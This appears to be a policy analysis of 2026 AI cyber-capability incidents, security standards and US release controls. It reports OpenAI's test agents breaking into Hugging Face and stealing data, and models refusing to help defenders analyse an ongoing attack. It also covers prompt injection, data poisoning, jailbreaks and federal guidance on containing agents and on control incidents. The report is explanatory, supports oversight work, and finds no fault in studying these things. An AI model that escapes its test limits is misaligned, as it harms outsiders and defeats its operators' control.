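Was any of this a surprise? Chris Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a congressional subcommittee on June 4 that it should not have been. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI companies fund, and declined to recommend any policy. The testimony described a steady trend. In 2024 an AI agent found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, during a US government competition. In 2025 researchers at Berkeley used the leading models of the time to find 15 zero-days in open-source software,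 and a Google system found about 20. Early that year other researchers had also forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Best models at the start of 2025 | about 60% |
| Forecast for early 2026 | 87% |
| Leading public models in early 2026 | about 80% |
| Mythos Preview, as reported by Anthropic | 93% |

Meserole calls the last figure only slightly above the forecast, which is right in percentage points. The gap looks larger when measured by failed tasks, since the forecast implied a 13% failure rate and Mythos Preview failed 7%, about half as many. A programming test also measures attack ability only indirectly, and Epoch AI's index, which is based mostly on exploit writing, put the model ahead of trend.

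Even if Meserole is right that these models followed a predictable trend, they are still dangerous. A steady trend strengthens the claim that restriction delays the danger by only months, because companies slightly behind on the same trend will soon reach the same point. But it weakens the case for emergency measures. Governments could have seen these models coming for nearly two years, which gave them time to consult and legislate, so they have less excuse for improvising.

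If Anthropic can't stop these abilities from spreading, Congress may not be able to either. Saxe thinks that trying to stop them "just clearly won't work" because it would take more cooperation between the US and China than they have achieved on Taiwan, Iran or climate change. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* accepts part of this argument and says that safeguards have to cover Chinese open models too, which would require negotiation as well as regulation. A purely national rule might therefore delay the spread only a little longer than a company's own decision would. That delay could still be worthwhile if defenders use the time, but it is a smaller benefit than advocates of binding rules sometimes suggest.

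### Companies fail to contain their models

The incidents of spring 2026 matter most to this claim, but some are better evidence than others. The leaks of a draft and of Claude Code's source suggest careless handling of internal material, but they don't show that a model is dangerous or how well Anthropic protects its weights. The private forum group is better evidence because its members used the restricted model itself. Totzek-Hallhuber told Knowles that this showed "how difficult it can be to keep these capabilities contained".

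The July incident is even stronger evidence. Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI about it in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). The models had stolen data from Hugging Face and broken into accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face's security team had detected and disrupted the attack by the time OpenAI contacted the company. Ogles and Ramirez were concerned that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack in real time. McKinney and Python found that developers detected most such incidents long afterwards, because they had not monitored their tests properly.

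Jake Williams, a researcher at IANS Research, suspected a plain control failure and dismissed OpenAI's description of the test system as "highly isolated" as either an excuse or marketing. EFF's writers agree that the precautions were old and well known, but they do not conclude that companies should be left to fix their own engineering. If some of the richest companies in the world skip basic precautions when the risk falls on others, that is a reason to make the precautions compulsory. It is a poor reason for a much broader law, because a duty to isolate and monitor tests would deal with this failure without restricting who may use a model.

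Governments are not clearly better than companies at testing models safely. AISI also had a safety test go wrong over the summer, and Ciaran Martin, in *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, stresses that AISI ran the operation, not the companies whose models it was testing. Any containment rule should therefore cover government testers too.

The other claims depend much less on the leaks. Even if Anthropic had leaked nothing, hospitals would suffer the harm from an attack, and OpenAI could set its own rules. The leaks do give some support to the complaint that outsiders cannot check what companies say, because the public first learned of Mythos from a document that Anthropic had not meant to publish.

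### Outsiders cannot check what companies say

In an April essay, Schneier and Lie complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but not how often the model raised false alarms. They point out that similar models that catch nearly every real bug also report plausible flaws in correct code. Without the false alarm rate, nobody could tell whether Mythos Preview replaced skilled people or made more work for them.

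Davi Ottenheimer, a security industry veteran, searched the model's 244-page system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a model. In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, Ottenheimer reports that the card contains no count or list of zero-days and no false-alarm rate. The word "thousands" appears once and refers to something else. When Anthropic gave more figures in May, Ottenheimer calculated that people had checked only about 8% of the model's 23,019 findings. Most of the checked findings were real, but they all came from the group the model had rated most serious, so the share of real findings among the rest could be lower.

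The problem affects several companies. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Anthropic overstated how far others could verify its results, and found similar limits in system cards from OpenAI and Google. After the Hugging Face break-in, other AI executives publicly demanded details from OpenAI. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on July 24 that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had disclosed even the exact date of the attack. Fuller reports followed about a month later.

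Many sceptics go further and say companies inflate the danger to help them sell. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) calls the Mythos announcement "obviously self-serving". Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* notes that Anthropic had already credited its previous model, Opus 4.6, with finding over 500 zero-days, and that the score on one security benchmark rose only from 66.6% to 83.1%. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models.

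These points show that Mythos Preview was less of a break with the past than the announcement suggested, but not that it was harmless. Repeating a discovery is easier than making it, because the published example shows what to look for. Newport's comparison concerns finding flaws, but the bigger change was in exploiting them. In one test on Firefox, Anthropic's previous best model produced two usable attacks and Mythos Preview produced 181. Those figures come from Anthropic, but AISI's independent tests support the same conclusion. Schneier, an early sceptic, wrote in May that the announcement "contained an essential truth".

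People who think Anthropic exaggerates should want an independent audit at least as much as people who believe all its claims. Auditors have interests too. Marius Hobbhahn, who called the July incident a "wake-up call", runs Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies and would presumably gain from compulsory testing.

This claim has weakened since April because government testers have examined several of the strongest models and published results. But the companies gave them access voluntarily and could refuse it for a model they expected to do badly.

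### A private firm decides who gets defended first

Schneier and Lie think Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but they object to it making "unilateral decisions" about which infrastructure to protect first. Their objection is partly technical. Models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and the makers of that software were among the first to get access. Factory control systems, medical device software and regional banks' systems are less like that data. An attacker who knows one of these fields could supply the expertise a model lacks, but the defenders who know it best were not on Anthropic's list. Schneier and Lie therefore want access for specialists in these fields, whose expertise fifty large companies cannot replace.

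Whoever controls the model controls what happens to the flaws it finds. CEPA's *What’s the best way to defend against AI hacking?* asks who should decide, when a private company holds the model, whether to disclose a flaw, to whom and when. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that European governments have asked why an American company should make decisions that affect their national security. Anthropic addressed some of these complaints in October by accepting applications, but it still sets the criteria.

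A government might make worse choices than a company about who gets access. Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* argues that the state is the only legitimate actor with a reason to use Mythos to make the world less secure, since its agencies exploit flaws in other countries' systems. The US has a standing process for deciding which of the flaws it knows about it should disclose. In the spring, the US government also reportedly resisted Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organisations to Glasswing. These are good reasons not to let an intelligence agency decide who gets access, but they are weak objections to public criteria that a company must apply and an outsider can review.

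The most practical objection comes from defenders, who say restrictions hinder them more than attackers. When export controls took Fable 5 off the market in June, Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift them. The letter had 126 signatures when SC Media published *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and said that comparable abilities were available elsewhere, including in an open Chinese model. Saxe adds that serious attackers avoid closed models because the companies monitor how they are used.

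The startup founder Zack Korman noticed at the time that the letter's statements conflict, because if several other models are about as good, defenders lose little when one disappears. Some signatories also run companies that build on these models, and Ottenheimer, who also opposed the export controls, accused some of them of playing down a threat they had earlier emphasized. The letter still calls for regulation that is based on scientific evidence, made through a democratic process, and no more restrictive than safety requires.

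A better example came in July, when American models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an ongoing attack by OpenAI's models, because studying malicious code looks much like writing it. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own servers. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Kahn and Forlini.

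No law had required those refusals. The companies had designed the safeguards themselves, so the episode counts against voluntary restrictions as much as against compulsory ones. It does show that a rule on access would have to give victims a quick way to get an unrestricted model during an attack. Other proposals, such as duties to report incidents, monitor tests or submit to audits, would barely affect defenders because they don't make a model refuse anything.

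Robert Trager, who codirects the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, expects governments to restrict open models with strong cyber abilities. He said that "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them," and thinks governments would then have to provide AI defences much as they provide physical ones.

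## What do existing security standards fail to cover?

Most security standards protect the information and systems of the organisation that adopts them. They are enough to deal with a badly configured file store or a stolen password, but they do little to stop a company's own model from breaking into somebody else's computers. US agencies issued detailed guidance on that danger only in October 2026, and it is voluntary for developers.

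### What a certificate means

A company can offer several kinds of evidence that it takes security seriously, some much stronger than others. Two of the frameworks below come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The newest is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI.

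| Standard | Published | What a company can show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) | 2022 | A certificate from an accredited auditor |
| SOC 2 (services to customers) | 2017, guidance revised 2022 | A report by an independent accountant |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | 2024 | Its own assessment |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | 2023 | Its own assessment |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (management of AI) | 2023 | A certificate from an accredited auditor |
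| ETSI's EN 304 223 (security of AI) | 2025 | An assessment against a companion document |

ISO/IEC 27001 concerns how a company chooses and runs its protections. The company first defines a scope, which may be the whole business or a single product. It then assesses the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the information in that scope, compares its measures with an annex of 93 controls, and explains any it leaves out. An auditor checks that the company follows this process. A certificate doesn't mean an attacker couldn't get in, because the company may accept a risk. A buyer also has to read the scope to learn whether it includes, for example, the computers that store a model's weights.

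For SOC 2, the accountant uses criteria from the AICPA, the professional body of US accountants, in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. A "Type 1" report assesses the design of the company's controls on one date, and a "Type 2" report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The accountant judges the controls against the company's own commitments, mainly to its customers. These commitments don't cover a hospital that has never dealt with an AI developer.

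The NIST Cybersecurity Framework lists results for organisations to aim for, in six groups: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Organisations use it to find their own weak points, and NIST does not certify them.

### Standards written for AI

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is broader and covers harm to individuals, other organisations and society, but it lets each user decide how much risk to tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001, which applies the method of ISO/IEC 27001 to AI, is also broader. A certified company must assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, using criteria it largely sets itself, and an auditor checks that it did. In principle, a developer could record that its model writes exploits, judge the risk acceptable and keep its certificate.

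ETSI's standard is more specific. It builds on a British government code of practice and on joint guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so it requires developers to test every model they release but only recommends that they use independent testers. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires it.

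NIST is still developing security controls for AI agents, which are models that act on computers with little supervision. Its main project, described in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, adapts the agency's existing catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. NIST now uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order of September 29 changed the official term. The project's plans include separate sets of controls for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI in January 2026, but on October 20 the project's page still listed no draft for agents.

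NIST (2026) has also drafted a classification of attacks on AI, with a focus on agents, and is taking comments until December 18. The classification should give security staff common terms for these attacks, but it doesn't require anyone to defend against them.

### Manipulated inputs and poisoned data

An attacker can manipulate a model using only text. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model may follow them as if its user had typed them. Ordinary software guards against hostile input by checking its form, such as by accepting only dates in a date field. That doesn't work well for a model, because its instructions and the material it reads are both plain text. ETSI requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand such attacks, but sets no test that systems must pass.

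The systems for tracking security flaws also have trouble with AI. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) describes the two main ones. CVE gives each publicly known flaw its own number, and CVSS scores its severity. Both work well for conventional flaws in AI software. For example, a flaw in MLflow, a program for managing machine-learning projects, is numbered CVE-2023-6975 and has a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

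A jailbreak can't be traced to a faulty line of code, and it may stop working after the developer retrains the model or adjusts a filter. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that CVE was made for static flaws in code and proposes severity scores that can change over time. Anthropic's jailbreak scale is another attempt to address this gap.

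Poisoned training data is even harder to catch. The attacker plants material on public websites and waits for a developer to collect it. Conventional controls protect data from tampering once a company holds it, but this data is already poisoned by then. ETSI acknowledges that developers will probably discover the poison only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document where public data came from, and recommends recording the address and time of collection for each page. A developer who hears of an attack can then check whether it used the poisoned pages, but the records can't remove their effect from a model already trained on them.

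### Stolen weights and borrowed logins

Existing standards fit model weights best, because weights are a confidential file and the usual controls on access, encryption and monitoring apply. How strong the protection should be remains an open question. ETSI requires it to be "proportionate", which lets the developer decide whose losses to count.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer faces a 1% chance each year that someone steals its weights. The theft would cost the developer $2 billion, and attacks with the stolen model would cost other people $20 billion.

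Developer's expected loss: 1% × $2 billion = $20 million a year

Everyone's expected loss: 1% × ($2 billion + $20 billion) = $220 million a year

A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would look wasteful under the first calculation but cheap under the second. ISO/IEC 27001 permits the developer to use the larger figure, but an auditor checking the developer's method has no fixed rule that requires it.

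Agents raise a different problem because they often need passwords or keys to do their work. Under the long-standing rule of least privilege, each user gets only the access a task requires. ETSI explicitly applies this rule to AI systems and requires a risk assessment of the permissions they hold on other systems.

Least privilege doesn't establish who an agent is acting for. If an employee lets an agent use the company's payment system under the employee's own login, the log may show only the employee, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the employee or the agent sent the money. Two industry coalitions raised this problem with NIST. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, they point out that bot-detection tools are mainly meant to block automation and can't confirm that a person has authorised a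 particular agent. They want standards that cryptographically tie each agent to the person it acts for.

NIST has also begun to work on identity and authorization controls for AI agents. A practical guide will follow if the project goes ahead, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. On October 27 the agency was still publishing design principles, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series.

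### Models that nobody has released

ETSI's testing requirement applies to models that developers release to operators or users. Its standard also requires separate development environments with least privilege, but the specific reason it gives is to protect training data. A developer that followed the standard would have some of the barriers needed to contain an agent, though they would be designed to stop information from leaking.

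The guidance that addresses containment directly is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. NIST's part came from CAISI, which the same executive order renamed. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. It is aimed especially at unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, according to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026).

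The document introduces the term "control incident". This is an event in which an agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that break the limits its operator has set. It also defines a near-miss, so that companies can learn from an agent that almost got out. To prevent both, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers:

- run agents on machines they use once and then discard
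- let agents reach only approved network addresses, through a gateway that someone monitors
- look for ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved
- assume that agents will frequently find and exploit any weakness in the controls
- prepare a quick way to stop an agent.

The agencies' definition of a control incident has a gap. If an outsider hijacks an agent with a prompt injection, the agencies regard the agent's actions as instructed, so they don't treat the hijacking as the primary cause of a control incident. This exclusion makes some sense, since a hijacking has a human attacker and ordinary incident procedures apply. But the victim of a break-in suffers the same damage whether or not the agent was hijacked, and a developer investigating a live break-in may not know for days whether it was. The agencies also leave a scale for scoring the severity of control incidents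 to future work.

Japan AISI, the counterpart of Britain's institute, is more critical of the older procedures. It argues that frameworks such as NIST's incident guide, SP 800-61, do not deal adequately with AI that nobody can control and whose reasons nobody can observe. A company that can't tell how far an incident extends may end up shutting everything down. The American agencies built their practices on the same guide, adding to it where agents differ from ordinary software.

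### What a model can do to strangers

A developer can meet ISO/IEC 27001 perfectly while a customer uses its model to attack someone else, because auditors check whether the developer's own information stays confidential, correct and available. If a customer used the model to write an exploit for hospital software and the hospital lost its records, the developer's weights and customer data would still be safe and its service would still be available.

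NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or information, from control incidents, which have an AI system as their source. The general security standards treat the organisation mainly as a target. NIST's planned controls for AI seem to keep this focus, since NIST says they aim to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability of information and users".

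ETSI has a category for outsiders, "affected entities", but defines them as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. That definition poorly describes a company whose network an agent has just entered. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers help affected entities contain an incident. It suggests agreeing the procedure in contracts with users, which leaves out outsiders who have no contract.

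The NIST document closest to the problem is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which addresses harm people cause with a model. NIST lists it as a draft.

### Would the standards have prevented the incidents of 2026?

Three incidents from earlier in the year show how much depends on which danger a standard addresses.

| Incident | Existing controls | Did they cover it? |
|---|---|---|
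| Anthropic's public file store, March | Access control and classification of information in ISO/IEC 27001; access criteria in SOC 2 | Yes |
| Strangers using Mythos Preview through a contractor, April | Supplier security and account management in ISO/IEC 27001; checks on outside providers in ETSI's standard | Mostly, but with no stricter rule for a dangerous model |
| OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, July | Network separation and monitoring in ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Partly, because these controls do not exist mainly to protect outsiders |

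The file store leaked because Anthropic did not follow advice already found in all of the general standards, which is to keep unpublished files private unless someone decides otherwise. A new standard would only have repeated that advice. Certification did not prevent the leak either. Anthropic had announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, 14 months earlier, though that standard concerns the management of AI more than website settings.

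The contractor case is less clear. Shared logins and careless suppliers are old problems with well-known remedies. But under the standards, a leaked login to Mythos Preview would count much like a leaked login to any other confidential service, and Anthropic would decide whether Mythos Preview needed more care.

Well-known precautions could have prevented or limited the break-in at Hugging Face, but none of the standards in the table required OpenAI to protect a company it had no dealings with. The October practices, which appeared three months after the break-in, come much closer because they include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public.

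### An attempt to measure the gaps

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) tried to count the problems in AI frameworks, whereas complaints that these frameworks are vague usually rest on examples. Five researchers went line by line through three documents: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from Britain's privacy regulator (the ICO), and ALTAI, the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI. They looked for "security concerns", meaning any recommendation that could weaken security if someone followed it as written. They rated each concern for likelihood, from 1 to 5, and severity, from 1 to 4, and multiplied the two ratings.

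The researchers found 136 concerns. Their agreement was high, between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Four industry experts then checked a subset, chosen mainly from the most serious concerns, and the researchers kept a finding only if at least three experts accepted it. A typical concern was that the NIST framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them.

The headline result is that the NIST framework leaves 69% of identified risks "unaddressed". This is easy to misread. By the researchers' own definition, the figure is the share of their listed concerns that they rated high or extremely high. It is not the share of all security risks that the framework misses, which nobody has measured. The percentages also don't match the ratings that Madhavan and colleagues report in their text:

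| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.2% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.0% |

When the shares are calculated from the counts, the three documents are almost equally bad, and the ICO toolkit no longer ranks last. The researchers may have used a different cut-off for the published shares. One of their tables also swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI.

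Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, that they may have overlooked concerns, and that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were never meant as security standards. They finished the work in May 2024, before agents were a serious worry, and did not examine ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2. Some of their examples, such as a fatal crash of a self-driving Uber car, are not security breaches. The audit is decent evidence that a company can follow these frameworks and remain insecure, but it does not show which framework is best and hardly covers the danger that a model poses to third parties.

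### What the EU AI Act leaves open

Laws can require what voluntary standards only recommend, but they have the same problem with definitions. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and secure, including against attacks such as poisoned data and manipulated inputs. But as Riegler and colleagues point out, it does not define "robust" in a testable way.

This matters because a model's result can depend heavily on how the tester counts successes, as their jailbreak experiment showed. The EU's legislators knew that measurement was unfinished, since Article 15 also tells the European Commission to encourage benchmarks. There is now more time to develop them because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

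Article 15 of the EU AI Act would not apply to Mythos or GPT-6 Astra just because they are good at hacking. They are general-purpose models, and a separate part of the Act covers the most powerful models of that kind. Developers of those models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks" since August 2025, and the EU AI Office can now enforce this. The Act therefore covers harm to outsiders more fully than the security standards do.

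It is less clear who answers for the harness. The Act gives duties to providers, deployers, distributors and importers of AI. Take a security firm that downloads an open-weight model and builds software around it that finds flaws the model could never find alone. Riegler and colleagues argue that the firm fits none of these roles well, for several reasons:

- A provider's duties begin when it puts a system on the market or into service, and many firms use a harness only internally.
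- Someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, but it is uncertain whether an open-weight general-purpose model counts as a high-risk system in the first place.
- Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the computing power of the original training. Building a harness takes none.

The point about internal use is weaker than it looks, because the Act counts a company's own use as putting a system into service, although it exempts most research and testing before that. The argument about computing power is stronger, because the Commission measures a modification by the computing power used to train it, while a harness can transform what a model does without any training.

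Other EU laws already place responsibility on whoever assembles the final product. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must check the components it builds in, including free software, and can't pass all responsibility back to their makers. Riegler and colleagues want a similar principle for harnesses, with a narrow purpose. Testers, integrators and buyers who rely on a measure of a model's abilities would have to assess the whole system and report which part produced the result. They accept that criminals would ignore this duty. ETSI's definition of "developer" includes anyone responsible for adapting an AI system, so a harness builder who wanted to follow its standard would at least know which requirements apply.

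### Are the old standards flexible enough?

One good argument for leaving the standards alone is that general wording lets a company apply an old control to a new danger. NIST's main AI project depends on this. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay consists of controls derived by tailoring an existing baseline. Even the October guidance on agents is mostly familiar. Of the ten technical measures under its first practice, eight refer to specific items in the Cybersecurity Framework. The other two are to give the agent clear limits for its task and to write a policy for automatic responses if the agent exceeds them.

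Basic measures also seem to work against AI-assisted attackers. NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) reports that the agency validated its advice, such as patching and multi-factor login, against AI-generated attack plans and flaws found by AI. Another standard might even do harm, because AI security frameworks are already too fragmented and too hard to enforce, according to a commentary in SC Media.

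The NSA's evidence concerns defended networks. It gives hospitals a good reason to install patches instead of waiting for a new standard, although the agency warns that its measures don't cover every form of attack. But it has no bearing on what an AI developer owes a hospital. The flexibility of ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't settle that either, because a developer may receive a certificate whether or not its risk assessment includes losses to outsiders.

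The techniques are available, but current standards mostly lack an obligation to protect outsiders. A short addition to ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 could require developers to consider harm to outsiders when they decide how strictly to contain a model, and to warn anyone their model attacks. This would cause less fragmentation than a new framework, and auditors already know how to check whether a company follows a procedure.

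Checking how developers build AI models wouldn't reveal how dangerous a particular model is. Schneier's *On AI Security* recommends a report which argues that benchmarks can't measure security. The report also argues that, over 30 years, software engineers moved from attacking finished programs towards standards for how to build them. If AI follows the same path, certificates will describe how developers work, and someone will still have to test the models.

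## How does the United States government now control releases?

No US law requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. But in June 2026 the Trump administration used an export-control order to take two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI held back its newest models from the public at the administration's request. The administration has since written a procedure for reviewing new models. Companies join voluntarily, and the public is not allowed to read the procedure.

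### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to set up a review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. The administration had fought internally for weeks over how restrictive and mandatory the review should be.

The review starts with a classified test of those capabilities. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define the term any further. A developer therefore has to ask the government whether its model counts.

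Keeping the test secret prevents anyone from training a model to do well or badly on its questions. That reason applies much less to the threshold, but according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold is classified too.

Developers of covered models can then give the government up to 30 days of access before they give the models to "other trusted partners". The order sets no limit on how long the partners' stage can last, so the public may get a model well after the government's 30 days end. A leaked earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days.

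The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing them, although early access can be valuable to a security company.

The same section of the order ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because it restricts only what agencies can do under that section. It does not stop agencies from using their powers under other laws, and a later clause expressly preserves those powers. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

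The Congressional Research Service lists three gaps in the voluntary review: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems gives attackers a new target.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on June 9. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the release but failed, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

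On June 12, 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objects that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

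The directive did not mention American users, but they lost access too. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A payment card or an American internet address does not show whether someone is a citizen. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everybody.

Transformer argues that the government wanted this result and knew the directive would produce it. This has some support, because the official also said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. That aim fits a general recall better than a limit on foreigners, since Americans can attack government computers too.

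Anthropic thought the recall was a mistake. It said applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new frontier releases, because no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak. It later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit.

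These results suggest that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, which would put it at the bottom of Anthropic's severity scale. However, Anthropic was judging its own case. The results also cover only the flaws in the report, so they do not show what else attackers might have found with the same technique.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary programming more often. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, that weakens the case for the recall.

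On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic published four:

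- It will give the government early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Officials can test the safeguards too, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- It will tell the government promptly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.
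- It will work with other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic was already doing some of this work. The first commitment closely resembles the voluntary review in the June 2 order, but Anthropic made it while the government was keeping the company's best public model offline.

### Is using a model an export?

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the Commerce Department's legal case was weak. The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but it applied to all foreign nationals, including those with no link to those countries or to military intelligence.

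It is harder to say whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. Under the export regulations, releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign employee who works directly with the weights probably does receive the technology. A customer sees only the answer, not the weights or the source code. In 2016 the department's export bureau explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

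The department could reply that customers can copy a model by distillation. The essay counters that a skilled programmer can similarly reconstruct part of the source code from a finished program, yet the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exclude finished programs. This is a good argument about how the regulations treat similar cases, but it is less convincing about the danger, because distillation can be automated.

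A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

Even if the directive was lawful, this power is an odd way to recall a model. The directive affected American users only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. If AI companies start checking nationality, a similar directive would leave a dangerous model on sale throughout the United States. This is a realistic possibility because Anthropic already checks government photo ID for individuals who apply to its cyber programme.

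### A staged release by request

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked, but not ordered, OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure of the model's safeguards.

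OpenAI started a limited preview the next day with around 20 approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the strongest version did not reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete attack on its own. OpenAI accepted the preview as the best route to a wider release, but said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

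CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model. But OpenAI also said it had received a green light from the government, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

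The official was right that no law required permission. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's model off the market, and the company waited for approval before releasing its own.

### Why critics call this licensing

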